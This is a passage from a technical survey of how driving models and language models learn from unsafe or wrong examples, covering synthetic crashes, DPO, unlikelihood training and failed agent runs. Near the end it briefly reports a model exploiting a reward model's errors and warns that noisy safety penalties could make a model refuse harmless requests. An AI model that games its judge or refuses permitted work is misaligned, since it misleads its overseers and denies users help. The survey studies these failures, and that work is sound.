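Recording the speed solves the problem for all three methods. For a limit on a total, such as a patient's daily dose of a drug, the state needs to include the amount given so far. The learner can then identify which dose would exceed the limit, even if every dose is the same size.

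## Manufactured unsafe examples in driving

SafeMIL and OSIL learned from labeled unsafe runs recorded in simulators. Such runs are scarce on real roads because people who record good driving try not to crash, but developers can generate unsafe examples with a program. A *synthetic negative* is an example of behavior to avoid that a program constructed and nobody drove. The program also determines what happens next, so the example can be wrong about the consequences, whereas a *recorded failure* shows what happened to a real car.

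*Added noise* also alters recorded driving, but to teach the learner how to recover. Suppose a program moves a car 40 cm to the right of where the expert drove and draws a smooth path back to the center of the lane. The path is a positive example if the learner copies it. If it clips a parked car and training penalizes the overlap, it is a synthetic negative.

A driving model trained to imitate an expert needs examples of recovery because its errors add up. If it drifts 2 cm to the right in every 0.2-second step, after five seconds it is half a meter off center, where the expert seldom drove and so seldom showed how to get back. Crashes are even rarer in the driving logs. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) explains that nobody wants expert drivers to climb curbs or nearly hit things just to provide training data.

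Companies that test self-driving cars record *disengagements*, moments when a person takes over. *DRARL* (2025) reproduced two kinds of disengagement from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, with 100 cases of each. In one kind, another car overtakes across a double yellow line. The paper also had to allow for takeovers unrelated to the driving policy.

### Bending the expert's path

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018) made synthetic negatives for a driving network at Waymo. The network's input was a top-down drawing of an area 80 m square, showing the road, the route, traffic lights, other road users as boxes, and the car's past positions. It predicted the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a separate controller computed the steering and acceleration.

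The dataset had about 26 million examples (30 million in the paper's introduction). That is only 60 days of driving, with one example every 0.2 seconds, and neighboring examples are nearly identical. An expert who crashed once in 10,000 hours would average 0.14 crashes in 60 days of driving, and the actual data contained none.

The program altered a recorded path by moving the path's midpoint up to 0.5 m in each direction and turning the car by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth curve through the new point and the original start and end. It discarded curves that were too tight to drive but kept those that led to a collision or off the road. Altered examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn a tendency to swerve.

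Most of the resulting collisions should be narrow. If we ignore the change of direction, a random sideways shift of up to 50 cm causes contact 20% of the time when the expert passed a parked car with 30 cm to spare, and never when the expert left 60 cm.

The *collision loss* measures how far the predicted car overlaps other road users:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,\mathrm{Obj}(x,y).$$

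Here *W* and *H* are the width and height of the drawing in pixels, B is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and Obj is 1 where a pixel contains another road user and 0 elsewhere. The drawing has 400 × 400 pixels, each 20 cm wide. If the network assigns probability 1 to a position that overlaps a parked car by 1 m × 0.4 m, the overlap covers 10 pixels and the loss is 10/160,000. The loss falls to zero as soon as the boxes stop overlapping, so it does not penalize a narrow margin.

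The *on-road loss* does the same for overlap with anything that isn't road. The *geometry loss* penalizes any part of the car outside a car-wide strip along the target path, regardless of the car's speed.

The collision loss would have little effect without the altered paths. Once the network copies the recorded driving accurately, its predictions no longer overlap anything, so the loss is zero on every real example. The altered paths keep producing overlaps throughout training.

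However, the imitation loss rewards the network for copying those paths, including the collisions. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried *imitation dropout*, which switches off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples. This doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because the geometry loss stays on and also rewards following the altered path. Moving a 4.8 m long car aside by 0.4 m to clear the 10 overlapping pixels would put 48 pixels outside the strip. If overlapping pixels and pixels outside the strip have equal weight, slowing down and staying in the strip gives a lower loss than moving aside.

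### Which ingredient helped

The researchers added these ingredients one at a time and tested each version in simulation. All could follow a lane and stop for signs and red lights. The table shows two harder tests, each with 20 scenarios. The penalties include the three losses above and those for two extra tasks, predicting where the road is and how others will move.

| Training | Hits a parked car it should pass | Gets back to its lane after being displaced |
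|---|---|---|
| Cloning | About half | 0% |
| Altered paths added | About half | 50% |
| Altered paths and penalties added | About half | 50% |
| Same, with imitation at half weight | About half | 100% |
| Same, with imitation dropout | 10% | 100% |

On their own, the altered paths served as added noise, which taught the network to recover from a displacement at lower speeds but not to avoid a parked car. Adding penalties turned some of these paths into synthetic negatives. This made no visible difference until the researchers also weakened the imitation loss, since an unsafe example is of little use if another part of the training rewards the learner for copying it.

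The advantage of dropout over halving the weight is harder to explain. Both halve the weight of the imitation loss on average, so they minimize the same objective. The difference in results must come from the course of training or from chance. The 20 parked-car scenarios combined four places with five starting speeds, so they are not independent tests, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. At the highest speeds, some collisions were unavoidable.

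When the car came up behind a slow vehicle, the version with dropout did worse overall than the version with halved imitation. In the two scenarios with the largest difference in speed, the dropout version tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road.

These are *closed-loop* tests, in which the network's decisions determine what it sees next. An *open-loop* test only compares predictions with recorded positions. In an open-loop test on 10,000 examples, plain cloning was more accurate than the version with dropout, although it drove far worse in the closed-loop tests.

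*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) finds a large gap between the two kinds of test in current driving models too. *Lao Siji* (2026) shows this gap when adapting the driving software openpilot in simulations reconstructed from real drives. Training longer on recorded driving produced the best open-loop accuracy in its group of variants but added the most scenes where the car scored zero through its own fault.

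Waymo also tested ChauffeurNet in a minivan on a private track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. This shows the network could control a real car, but there are no collision figures from the track. Bansal and colleagues say the network was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning, and Waymo kept its existing planner.

### Negatives where other people will be

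*Social NCE* (Liu, Yan and Alahi, 2020) makes negatives by marking places the learner should avoid because someone else will be there, instead of altering whole paths.

The network turns the recent movements of everyone in a scene into one vector, and turns possible future positions into vectors too. A contrastive loss, of the same general kind as OSIL's, pulls the scene's vector toward that of the position where the expert went and pushes it away from those of the negatives, which are eight points in a circle around every other person's future position. With five pedestrians, this gives 40 negatives for each moment. The ordinary imitation loss still trains the robot's actions, and the contrastive loss affects only the internal description of the scene that the network uses to choose them.

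In a simulation with a crowd of five pedestrians, a robot trained by behavioral cloning on 5,000 runs collided in 11.1% of tests. Adding the manufactured negatives to its training lowered the rate to 3.4%. With the same loss but randomly placed negatives, the rate was 18.6%, higher than with no negatives. The trip took about 10.3 seconds in every case, so waiting doesn't explain the lower collision rate.

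Random negatives probably do harm because many of them are good places to go. If the expert passes a pedestrian on the left, a random point on the right counts as a negative, even though passing there would have been fine. The timing of the negatives also matters. Negatives one step ahead gave a collision rate of 11.2%, no better than plain cloning, while negatives three steps ahead gave 5.8%. Using negatives from all of the next four steps gave the lowest rate.

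The method also reduced collisions between predicted paths of real pedestrians, by a reported 37.0% for one forecasting model and 45.7% for another. These figures aren't comparable because the first compares average collision rates over five datasets, while the second averages five separate reductions, one of which is 100%. The second figure is about 33% when calculated the same way as the first.

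Liu and colleagues criticize penalties like ChauffeurNet's because they stop having any effect once the model fits the data well. Bansal and colleagues had already identified this problem and used altered paths to address it, so the criticism applies to the penalties without those paths. A weakness of *Social NCE* is that it assumes other people will walk to the same spot whatever the robot does. Its tests involved pedestrians and small robots in crowds, not cars.

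### The shortcut nobody took

A third way to get negatives is to infer them from what a good driver chose not to do. Suppose a driver takes a 7 km ring road to work, although the map shows a 4 km route through the old town. If the driver wants the shortest permitted route, the old-town route must break some rule that the learner doesn't know. The learner can add that route to the data as a negative, although nobody drove it.

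Like a failed trip, this negative shows only that something along the way is forbidden. With *z* = 1 for a forbidden street and *z* = 0 for a permitted one, it gives

$$z_{\text{Market}} + z_{\text{Church}} \ge 1.$$

If the driver uses Market Street on another day, only Church Street is left.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned this reasoning into a general method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, and Peng and Billard later used the same idea in their work on runs whose reward is too high. The method samples paths that have a lower cost than the demonstration and obey all the known limits, such as how sharply a car can turn. It then searches for sets of forbidden places that fit both the demonstrations and the sampled paths. A place is certainly forbidden only if every such set includes it.

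This all assumes that the demonstrator would have taken the shortcut if it were allowed. The driver must know that the shortcut exists, and the learner must use the driver's actual objective. Suppose the driver wants to save time, not distance. The ring road takes 7 minutes at 60 km/h and the old town takes 12 minutes at 20 km/h, so the old-town route is not a shortcut. A learner that models the driver as minimizing distance will then wrongly ban a legal street.

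Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by requiring a route to be shorter than the demonstration by a larger margin before it counts as forbidden. If the driver's route may be up to 50% longer than the best permitted one, only routes shorter than 7/1.5 ≈ 4.7 km count, which still includes the one through the old town. If it may be twice as long, the threshold falls to 3.5 km, and the learner can't conclude anything. In an experiment where people steered a simulated car, the researchers treated paths that scored below 90% of the demonstration on the quantity being minimized as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability of being unsafe fell as the score rose. This experiment had the largest error of those they compared.

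When the premise holds, the gain can be large. On a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area, 256 possible forbidden areas were consistent with the cells visited in four demonstrations. Adding the shorter paths as unsafe examples reduced this to 3. No new demonstrations were recorded, so all the extra information came from the premise. If one of the demonstrators had missed a permitted shortcut, the same calculation could have ruled out the true forbidden area.

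Even with perfect demonstrators, the method can identify with certainty only the outer edge of a forbidden area, to a depth of one time step of travel. For a car moving at 10 m/s with 0.2-second steps, that depth is 2 m. Any path that goes deeper must pass through the edge first, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why the driver stayed out.

### Rejected maneuvers and generated crashes

Many newer driving models propose several trajectories for the same scene, and developers can use some of these proposals as negative examples. *DriveDPO* (2025) uses *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to make a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. It samples trajectories from the model, scores their safety, and by default uses the unsafe one closest to the human driver's path as the rejected output. A trajectory that drives into a wall would be easier to find,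 but the model could learn to reject it without learning how much room to give a cyclist.

*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) likewise trains a model to avoid failures that lie near the expert's path, while keeping the original training objective. It contrasts such methods with TakeAD, which derives its preferences from recorded takeovers by experts.

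An ideal comparison would train the same model on equal numbers of recorded and synthetic failures. *VL-DPO* (2026) makes a related comparison, between preferences from people and preferences from a vision-language model. After the driving model learned to imitate the path that people rated highest, training on human preferences gave a rater feedback score of 8.01, and training on machine preferences gave 8.16. The difference may come from the number of comparisons, since people supplied only 3 per scene and the vision-language model supplied up to 11. Training on machine preferences also produced paths that were further from the recorded ones on average, at 2.88 compared with 2.67. Neither the rater scores nor the distances come from closed-loop driving.

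*AccidentSim* (2025) reconstructs collisions from written accident reports, with physically realistic movements. In closed-loop tests in the simulator SafeBench, a policy trained on these scenarios by reinforcement learning had an average collision rate of 7.3%, compared with 11.2% for one trained on scenarios from another generator, ChatScene. This suggests that physical realism helps, though the two generators may differ in other ways. The comparison doesn't include training on recorded crashes.

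The learner's own mistakes are another source of unsafe examples. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains a model in a simulation where other road users react to it. Compared with open-loop training, this reduced collision rates by up to 27.0% on the nuScenes dataset and up to 79.5% in the denser traffic of DeepScenario. *CRAFT* (2026) simulates each maneuver a policy could have chosen in situations it reached during simulated driving. The negatives therefore come from situations the policy reaches itself, which an altered expert path may never include.

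One scene can yield many preference pairs, so a test pair that is new to the model may still come from a scene used in training. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports that an audit of an earlier version of its preference study found that the evaluation could include scenes from the training pairs. The researchers then split the data by scene.

### The boundary or the generator

A synthetic failure is most useful if it resembles a mistake that the learner would make. The final policy in *Lao Siji* had 44 at-fault front collisions over three training runs. In 31 of the 35 where the researchers knew the human driver's timing, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. ChauffeurNet's alterations would hardly cover a lead that large, since moving a car forward by half a meter at 10 m/s puts it only 0.05 seconds ahead. To teach such a policy when to enter a junction, a program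 would have to change the car's timing along the path as well as the path.

The failure should also be avoidable. If a child steps out 8 m in front of a car traveling at 50 km/h, the car can't stop in time, because even hard braking takes about 12 m. Penalizing the collision doesn't show the learner what to do instead, and may only make it drive more slowly everywhere. If the child is 15 m away, the car can avoid the collision by braking, so comparing braking with carrying on shows the learner what to do. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trains the program that generates hazards to prefer scenarios that the car can survive.

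A simulator that gets the consequences of an action wrong can turn good driving into a negative example. Suppose a recorded car follows 15 m behind the learner's car, both at 10 m/s. The learner's car brakes for a child and stops in 10 m. The recorded car replays its original movements without braking and hits the learner's car from behind 2.5 seconds after the braking began. A program that labels every collision as unsafe would then teach the learner not to brake for children.

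A learner can also get the labels right by recognizing how the examples were made instead of what makes them unsafe. *RISE* (2026) describes a dataset in which a video model generates incidents from single frames of real drives, and another program estimates the car's movement from the generated video. If all the incidents are generated and all the safe clips are real, a network can separate them by slight flickering or by errors in the estimated movement. ChauffeurNet's drawings avoid the visual part of this problem, because a box looks the same in real and altered examples. But a bend in the car's past path could reveal that an example was altered. The researchers hid the past path in half of the examples, but they did so to keep the network from just continuing the car's earlier motion.

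The choice of crashes can also affect what a network learns. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that two earlier synthetic datasets contain only collisions at intersections. A network that compares these collisions with safe driving on all kinds of road could learn that intersections are dangerous without learning how to cross one safely.

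The best protection is to generate safe examples the same way as unsafe ones. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) simulated about 34,300 encounters at intersections and kept the roughly 25,000 that ended in a collision. This suits a benchmark about crash physics, but the roughly 9,000 discarded runs would have been valuable for teaching avoidance, because they ended safely and came from the same simulator with the same range of vehicles and speeds.

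*BranchDrive* (2026) matches its examples more closely. An expert program drives a simulated route up to a chosen point, the car performs a fixed maneuver for 2.5 seconds, and the expert then recovers. The simulator repeats the route with each maneuver in turn, so the versions, much like near misses, differ mainly in what the car did.

Even a matched pair can mislead a network that sees only camera images. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a case where the car ahead brakes and so grows larger in the image. The car ahead also grows larger if the learner's own car accelerates, so a model can appear to predict the braking when it has only tracked its own car's speed. The paper's cleanest test instead uses a vehicle that pulls out of a side street, and includes a run in which the vehicle never appears.

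Bansal and colleagues made a similar check on ChauffeurNet by running 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign and 20 with and without other vehicles, changing nothing else. The network behaved correctly in all of them, which is good evidence that it responded to the signs and vehicles themselves, at least in simple scenes. Repeating the check with a parked car at the side of a narrow street would test whether the network learned what the synthetic collisions were meant to teach.

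## Negative examples in language model training

Language models produce many wrong answers on their own, whereas developers of self-driving cars have to create most of their crash examples artificially. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and its policy gives the probability of each possible token. A demonstration can be a *response*, such as a worked solution to a math problem. It can also be the sequence of actions taken by an *agent*, a language model that operates software, for example by searching and clicking in an online shop.

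According to *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), language models are exposed to negative examples only in the final stage of training, after learning from large collections of text and from good responses.

### Four uses for a wrong answer

Suppose Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 more and gives 1 to a friend. She now has 4, but a model often answers 5 because it doesn't subtract the apple she gave away. A developer can do four things with this wrong answer.

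The simplest is to discard it. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, the model answers each question many times and then trains only on its correct responses.

The developer can also train the model to make the response less probable, or pair it with a correct response and train the model to favor the correct one over the wrong one.

The fourth option is to keep the response as training text but label it as bad. Users of the finished model then ask for responses with the "good" label. This lets the model learn from the correct parts of a bad response, such as 3 + 2 = 5. However, bad examples can backfire. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) showed that a small model learned passwords from examples where it was penalized for writing them.

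### What two losses do to three answers

*Unlikelihood training*, introduced in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), lowers the probability of chosen tokens. The negatives were typically tokens the model had already written, because the aim was to stop it from repeating itself. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) gives the loss at each position as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\sum_{c\in C}\log\big(1-p(c\mid x)\big),$$

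where *C* is the set of unwanted tokens and *x* is the text so far. The full loss, set out in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023), adds a multiple of this to the ordinary loss for copying good text.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the contrastive method of that name (DPO), which the driving models used to reject unsafe maneuvers. For a good response *g* and a bad response *b* to the same prompt, its loss is

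$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(g)}{\pi(b)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} .$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy from before training, β is a constant, and σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The loss falls as the model favors the good response more strongly than the copy does.

For example, suppose the model answers Alice's question with 4, 5 or 6, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. It computes these from a score for each answer, called a *logit*, by exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total. If we treat each answer as one token, a training step on the unlikelihood loss for "5" changes the logits in proportion to

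$$\Delta z_5 = -p_5, \qquad \Delta z_v = \frac{p_5\,p_v}{1-p_5}\quad\text{for every other answer } v .$$

The logit of "5" falls by 0.5, while those of "4" and "6" rise by 0.3 and 0.2. Both rise because the loss contains no information about which of them is right.

For DPO with "4" as the good response and "5" as the bad one, the changes are

$$\Delta z_4 = \beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \Delta z_5 = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \Delta z_6 = 0 .$$

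At the start, *m* is 0 and σ(−*m*) is 0.5, so with β = 0.1 the changes are +0.05 and −0.05. The table uses a step ten times as large for DPO, so that both methods lower the logit of "5" by 0.5.

| Answer | Before | After unlikelihood on "5" | After DPO, "4" over "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (right) | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| 5 (wrong) | 50% | 32% | 30% |
| 6 (wrong) | 20% | 26% | 20% |

DPO does better here because the pair identifies the right answer. But if "4" had started at 1% and "6" at 49%, over 90% of the probability lost by "5" would have gone to "6".

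The unlikelihood push shrinks with the probability of the wrong answer, while the DPO push depends on how far the model has moved from its copy. With β = 0.1, the DPO push falls to half its starting strength only when the odds of "4" against "5" have grown 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times. In a real network, responses also share most of their parameters, so lowering the probability of one can change the probabilities of others that the formulas leave unchanged.

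### An eight-fold gain on a flat curve

The best-known estimate of how much wrong answers help in training comes from Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modeled on the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models. Adding a model's own correct solutions to the training data helped as much as doubling the number of problems, while adding both its correct and wrong solutions helped as much as multiplying the number by eight.

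This gain depended on finding the step where a solution went wrong. For each wrong solution, the researchers had the model continue several times from every intermediate step to estimate its chance of still reaching the right answer. They cut the solution off at the first step where this chance was lowest, then used DPO to contrast the truncated solution with a correct one.

The estimate for each step was the chance that at least one of five continuations would succeed. That chance is 67% when a single continuation succeeds 20% of the time, so the step looks recoverable, but only 5% when a single continuation succeeds 1% of the time. The method therefore picks out mistakes that the model can seldom recover from.

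When the researchers paired whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones, DPO did no better than copying the correct solutions. Whole-solution pairs penalize the correct steps in a wrong solution and reward any bad steps in a correct one. Rewarding bad steps is a serious problem because a solution can contain them and still reach the right answer, much as the robot can drive through the pit and still reach cell 10. When Setlur and colleagues inserted bad steps into solutions that ended correctly, a model trained on those solutions did worse than the model that had generated the steps.

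The drop in error rate is also smaller than the factor of eight might suggest. With copied solutions, the error rate fell roughly as D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the amount of data. At those rates, eight times as much data cuts the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Part of the gain comes from the learner's own correct solutions. The wrong ones account for a factor of four, which cuts the error rate by about 19% and 7%.

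### Failed runs of agents

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to whole agent runs. Their method, *exploration-based trajectory optimization*, first trains a model to copy expert runs. The agent then attempts each training task once, and DPO trains it to favor whichever run earned the higher reward, its own or the expert's. On two of the three benchmarks, they repeated this cycle with the improved agent.

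A "failure" here only means the lower-scoring run of a pair. In the simulated shop, an agent that buys almost the right item can score 0.8 out of 1, and its run still counts as the failure when paired with a perfect purchase.

The table shows average rewards, multiplied by 100, for a 7-billion-parameter model. The middle column shows results from training on the expert runs and the agent's own successes, with its failures discarded.

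| Test | Copying experts | Adding own successes | Contrasting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Science experiments, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| Science experiments, new variations | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |
| Household tasks, familiar | 60.0 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| Household tasks, new variations | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

Contrasting the failures beat discarding them on every test, by 5.7 points on average. On the two sets of household tasks, the lead was eight tasks out of 140 and eight out of 134, so those results could partly be luck. The 10.7-point lead on new science tasks is more convincing.

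Other researchers mark failed runs instead. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes negative-aware training, a 2024 method by Renxi Wang and colleagues that puts a prefix on the whole run.

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) keeps failed runs in the data it uses to train a separate *world model*, which predicts what will follow an agent's action. The data came from 2,124 runs on science tasks and 1,941 on websites, and one version of the world model learns to predict whether the run will succeed or fail. Bad actions are useful here because they show how the environment responds. The world model doesn't have to imitate them, so there is less risk of teaching the agent to repeat them.

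A failed run can also serve as a good example of a different task. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses a language model to identify what a failed run achieved and rewrite the instruction to match. This is the reverse of the swap that Żołna and colleagues used to turn successes into failures. The method improved results by 7.6% to 11.4% over training only on successes, across four model families, and relabeling 3,000 runs cost about three dollars. Relabeling is dangerous when the run was unsafe. If an agent deletes a user's files while looking for a receipt, it has correctly carried out the instruction "delete the files", so relabeling would turn the accident into an example to follow.

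Some failures may still be worth discarding. *CLEANER* (2026) argues that when an agent's code crashes, the error stays in its history and adds noise to what it learns from later steps. This argument is strongest for failures unrelated to the lesson, such as a typo that the agent fixes a moment later.

### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested what a model learns if it trains only on its mistakes. The model wrote eight responses to each of 7,500 problems from MATH. A program compared each final answer with the key and gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. One version of the training used only the right responses, another used only the wrong ones, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, used both.

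The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 1 or 256 tries.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, right ones at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

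Training on mistakes alone improved first-try accuracy almost as much as PPO did. It also preserved the variety of the model's answers, whereas training only on correct responses made the model repeat the solutions it already favored. The differences on AIME at 256 tries are small, since the contest has 30 problems and a score of 53.3% means solving only two more problems than a score of 46.7%.

The explanation resembles the unlikelihood calculation. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, a wrong token with probability *p* is pushed down by *p*(1 − *p*), and the other tokens gain in proportion to their current probabilities. This works if the model already assigns the right answer a high probability. Qwen did, since it could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 tries before this training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines a model's existing knowledge and doesn't teach it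 entirely new behavior.

The factor (1 − *p*) protects ordinary words that occur in wrong answers, because the model is nearly certain of them. It also protects confident mistakes, since the push is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at *p* = 0.99. The unlikelihood loss would push the more confident mistake harder.

Performance declined when training on only wrong responses continued for hundreds of steps, but not when the researchers also included right responses at one-tenth weight. They tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning.

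*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives a reason not to infer from these negative-only results how much negative examples contribute to ordinary training, which also uses positive ones. When a model learns only from negative examples, they steadily determine what it moves toward. In PPO and a related method, GRPO, which combine right and wrong responses, the wrong responses showed no such lasting influence on the final model. In DPO, they had this influence on unfamiliar inputs, but only later in training.

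The choice of negatives matters too. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* reports that, during a critical phase of training, one more negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example. Plausible wrong answers were much more effective than others, as Winston's near misses would suggest. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. It also describes a finding from *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) that training a model directly on wrong reasoning can improve its results outside the training domain. Most steps in a wrong solution may well be sound, so copying it can teach something useful. This doesn't justify copying unsafe behavior, because one bad step may do all the harm.

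### Rejection with an anchor

Suppose a developer has only rejected responses and simply minimizes their log probability. As with the robot policy that Jang and colleagues tested, the objective then has no limit. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, solve this by tying the model to a reference model. With rejected responses only, they maximize

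$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

A small calculation shows how large β has to be. If we average over all the reference model's responses and count the accepted ones as zero in the first term, the objective becomes, apart from a constant,

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\big(\beta - b(y)\big)\log\pi(y),$$

where *b*(*y*) is 1 for rejected responses and 0 for the rest. Suppose people reject "5" in Alice's problem. With β = 1, "5" drops out and the model answers "4" 60% of the time and "6" 40% of the time. This is the same subtraction that SafeDICE performs on its pool. With β = 2, "5" keeps a probability of 33%. With β below 1, the term for "5" changes sign, and the model can improve its score forever by making "5" rarer. The experiments agree with this: in simulated control tasks, learning from rejections alone needed a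 β above 1.

The researchers also tested a robot that stacks objects. They had 140,000 recorded attempts of mixed quality and labeled the steps in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected, using a learned estimate of each action's value. Training the robot to imitate all the attempts earned a reward of 24. Adding the accepted steps as extra positive examples raised the reward to 26, adding the rejected steps as negative examples raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93.

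Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make the effect strong, so these numbers may overstate how much more useful rejections are than approvals. They also didn't test the simplest alternative, removing the rejected steps and cloning everything else. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from pushing away from bad behavior and how much from no longer copying it.

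### Failures of the reward model

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) proposes *failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning*, in which "failures" are pairs of responses that the learned reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. The method doesn't use failed demonstrations, so it isn't a version of Shiarlis and colleagues' method for language models, despite what its name suggests.

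The researchers first trained small language models to write less toxic text. For each prompt, they paired a response from before this training with one from after it, and assumed that the later one was better. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward from these pairs. If the estimated reward gives a rude reply 1.0 and a polite one 0.8, the pair counts as a failure, even though the polite reply is fine. The method adds a correction term to the reward and trains that term on the failed pairs, requiring a larger gap between the two scores.

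Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement shrinks the set of possible rewards. But in the linear case, any reward that meets the original margin on every pair can be multiplied by a constant to meet the larger one. This doesn't change which response the reward favors, so the theorem doesn't rule out any ranking, an objection the paper doesn't raise. The extra attention to difficult pairs may still help in practice, because it changes which reward training finds.

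When the researchers retrained a model with the recovered rewards, about 6% of its responses were toxic, compared with 9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward. The evidence that the method recovers the true reward is weaker. According to the text, the version that finds failures without labels had the lowest distance from the true reward, but in the paper's table its distances are 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.69 and 0.71 for the standard methods. A version that used true toxicity labels to find the failures had the lowest distance, 0.63.

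### From answer keys to safety labels

Math answers can be checked against an answer key, but people disagree about whether a response is unsafe. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are unsafe, and a rater correctly judges 90% of the unsafe responses and 90% of the safe ones. The rater flags 9% of all responses correctly and another 9% wrongly, so half of the flagged responses are safe. If the developer discards all the flagged responses, only 1.2% of the remaining data is unsafe, but some good data is lost. If the developer penalizes them all instead, half of the penalties fall on acceptable behavior.

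The problem gets worse as the model improves. Once only 1% of its responses are unsafe, about 92% of the flagged ones are safe. Zhu and colleagues see it as an advantage that training on mistakes stops when the model no longer makes them. But a fallible rater keeps flagging safe responses, so the penalties never stop, and the model may start refusing harmless requests.

A model can also learn to exploit the errors of a learned judge. Abdolmaleki and colleagues observed this when they trained a small Gemma model on scores from a reward model. The version that used both accepted and rejected responses learned fastest, but it was also the quickest to exploit errors in the scores. Its quality, as judged separately by GPT-4, fell partway through training.

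Training on a model's own recent mistakes, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, would hardly ever penalize rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous response once in 1,000 tries, eight tries have a 0.8% chance of producing it. Recorded unsafe demonstrations could supply the missing examples, but the math experiments don't test them. Setlur and colleagues' way of finding the bad step is also hard to transfer to agents because it requires repeated tries from the same point. A model can resume a half-written solution many times, but an agent can't unsend an email. A simulated copy of the software would allow the agent to try again.

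Abdolmaleki and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, but their experiments don't show whether the company trains its deployed models on recorded unsafe behavior. None of the experiments described here trained a model on disputed safety labels.

The gains should therefore carry over best to safety rules that a program can check, such as whether an agent changed files outside its own folder. Such a rule works like an answer key, and the model usually has an acceptable alternative, such as asking for permission. When labels are disputed, it is probably better to discard doubtful responses and penalize only those that several raters independently call unsafe. If 10% of responses are unsafe and each rater is 90% accurate, half of the responses that a single rater calls unsafe are actually safe. Requiring three independent raters to agree lowers that share to about 1%, though the improvement would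 be much smaller if the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

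## Avoidance that is spurious or too broad

Even if every label is correct, a learner can learn to avoid the wrong things from bad examples. Suppose all the recorded falls in the corridor happened in the evening, when a lamp was on. A robot that stops driving whenever the lamp is on shows *spurious avoidance*, because it avoids a feature that accompanied the failures but didn't cause them. A robot that avoids the ledge as well as the pit shows *overbroad avoidance*, because it avoids acceptable behavior that resembles the failures.

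In *displacement*, the learner replaces the bad behavior with another unwanted one. For example, the robot turns around at cell 4 and parks in the doorway. In *contamination*, the learner picks up the bad behavior from the examples that were supposed to prevent it. For example, the robot always took the ledge before it trained on recordings of falls, but now it sometimes drives into the pit.

### An action the expert takes half the time

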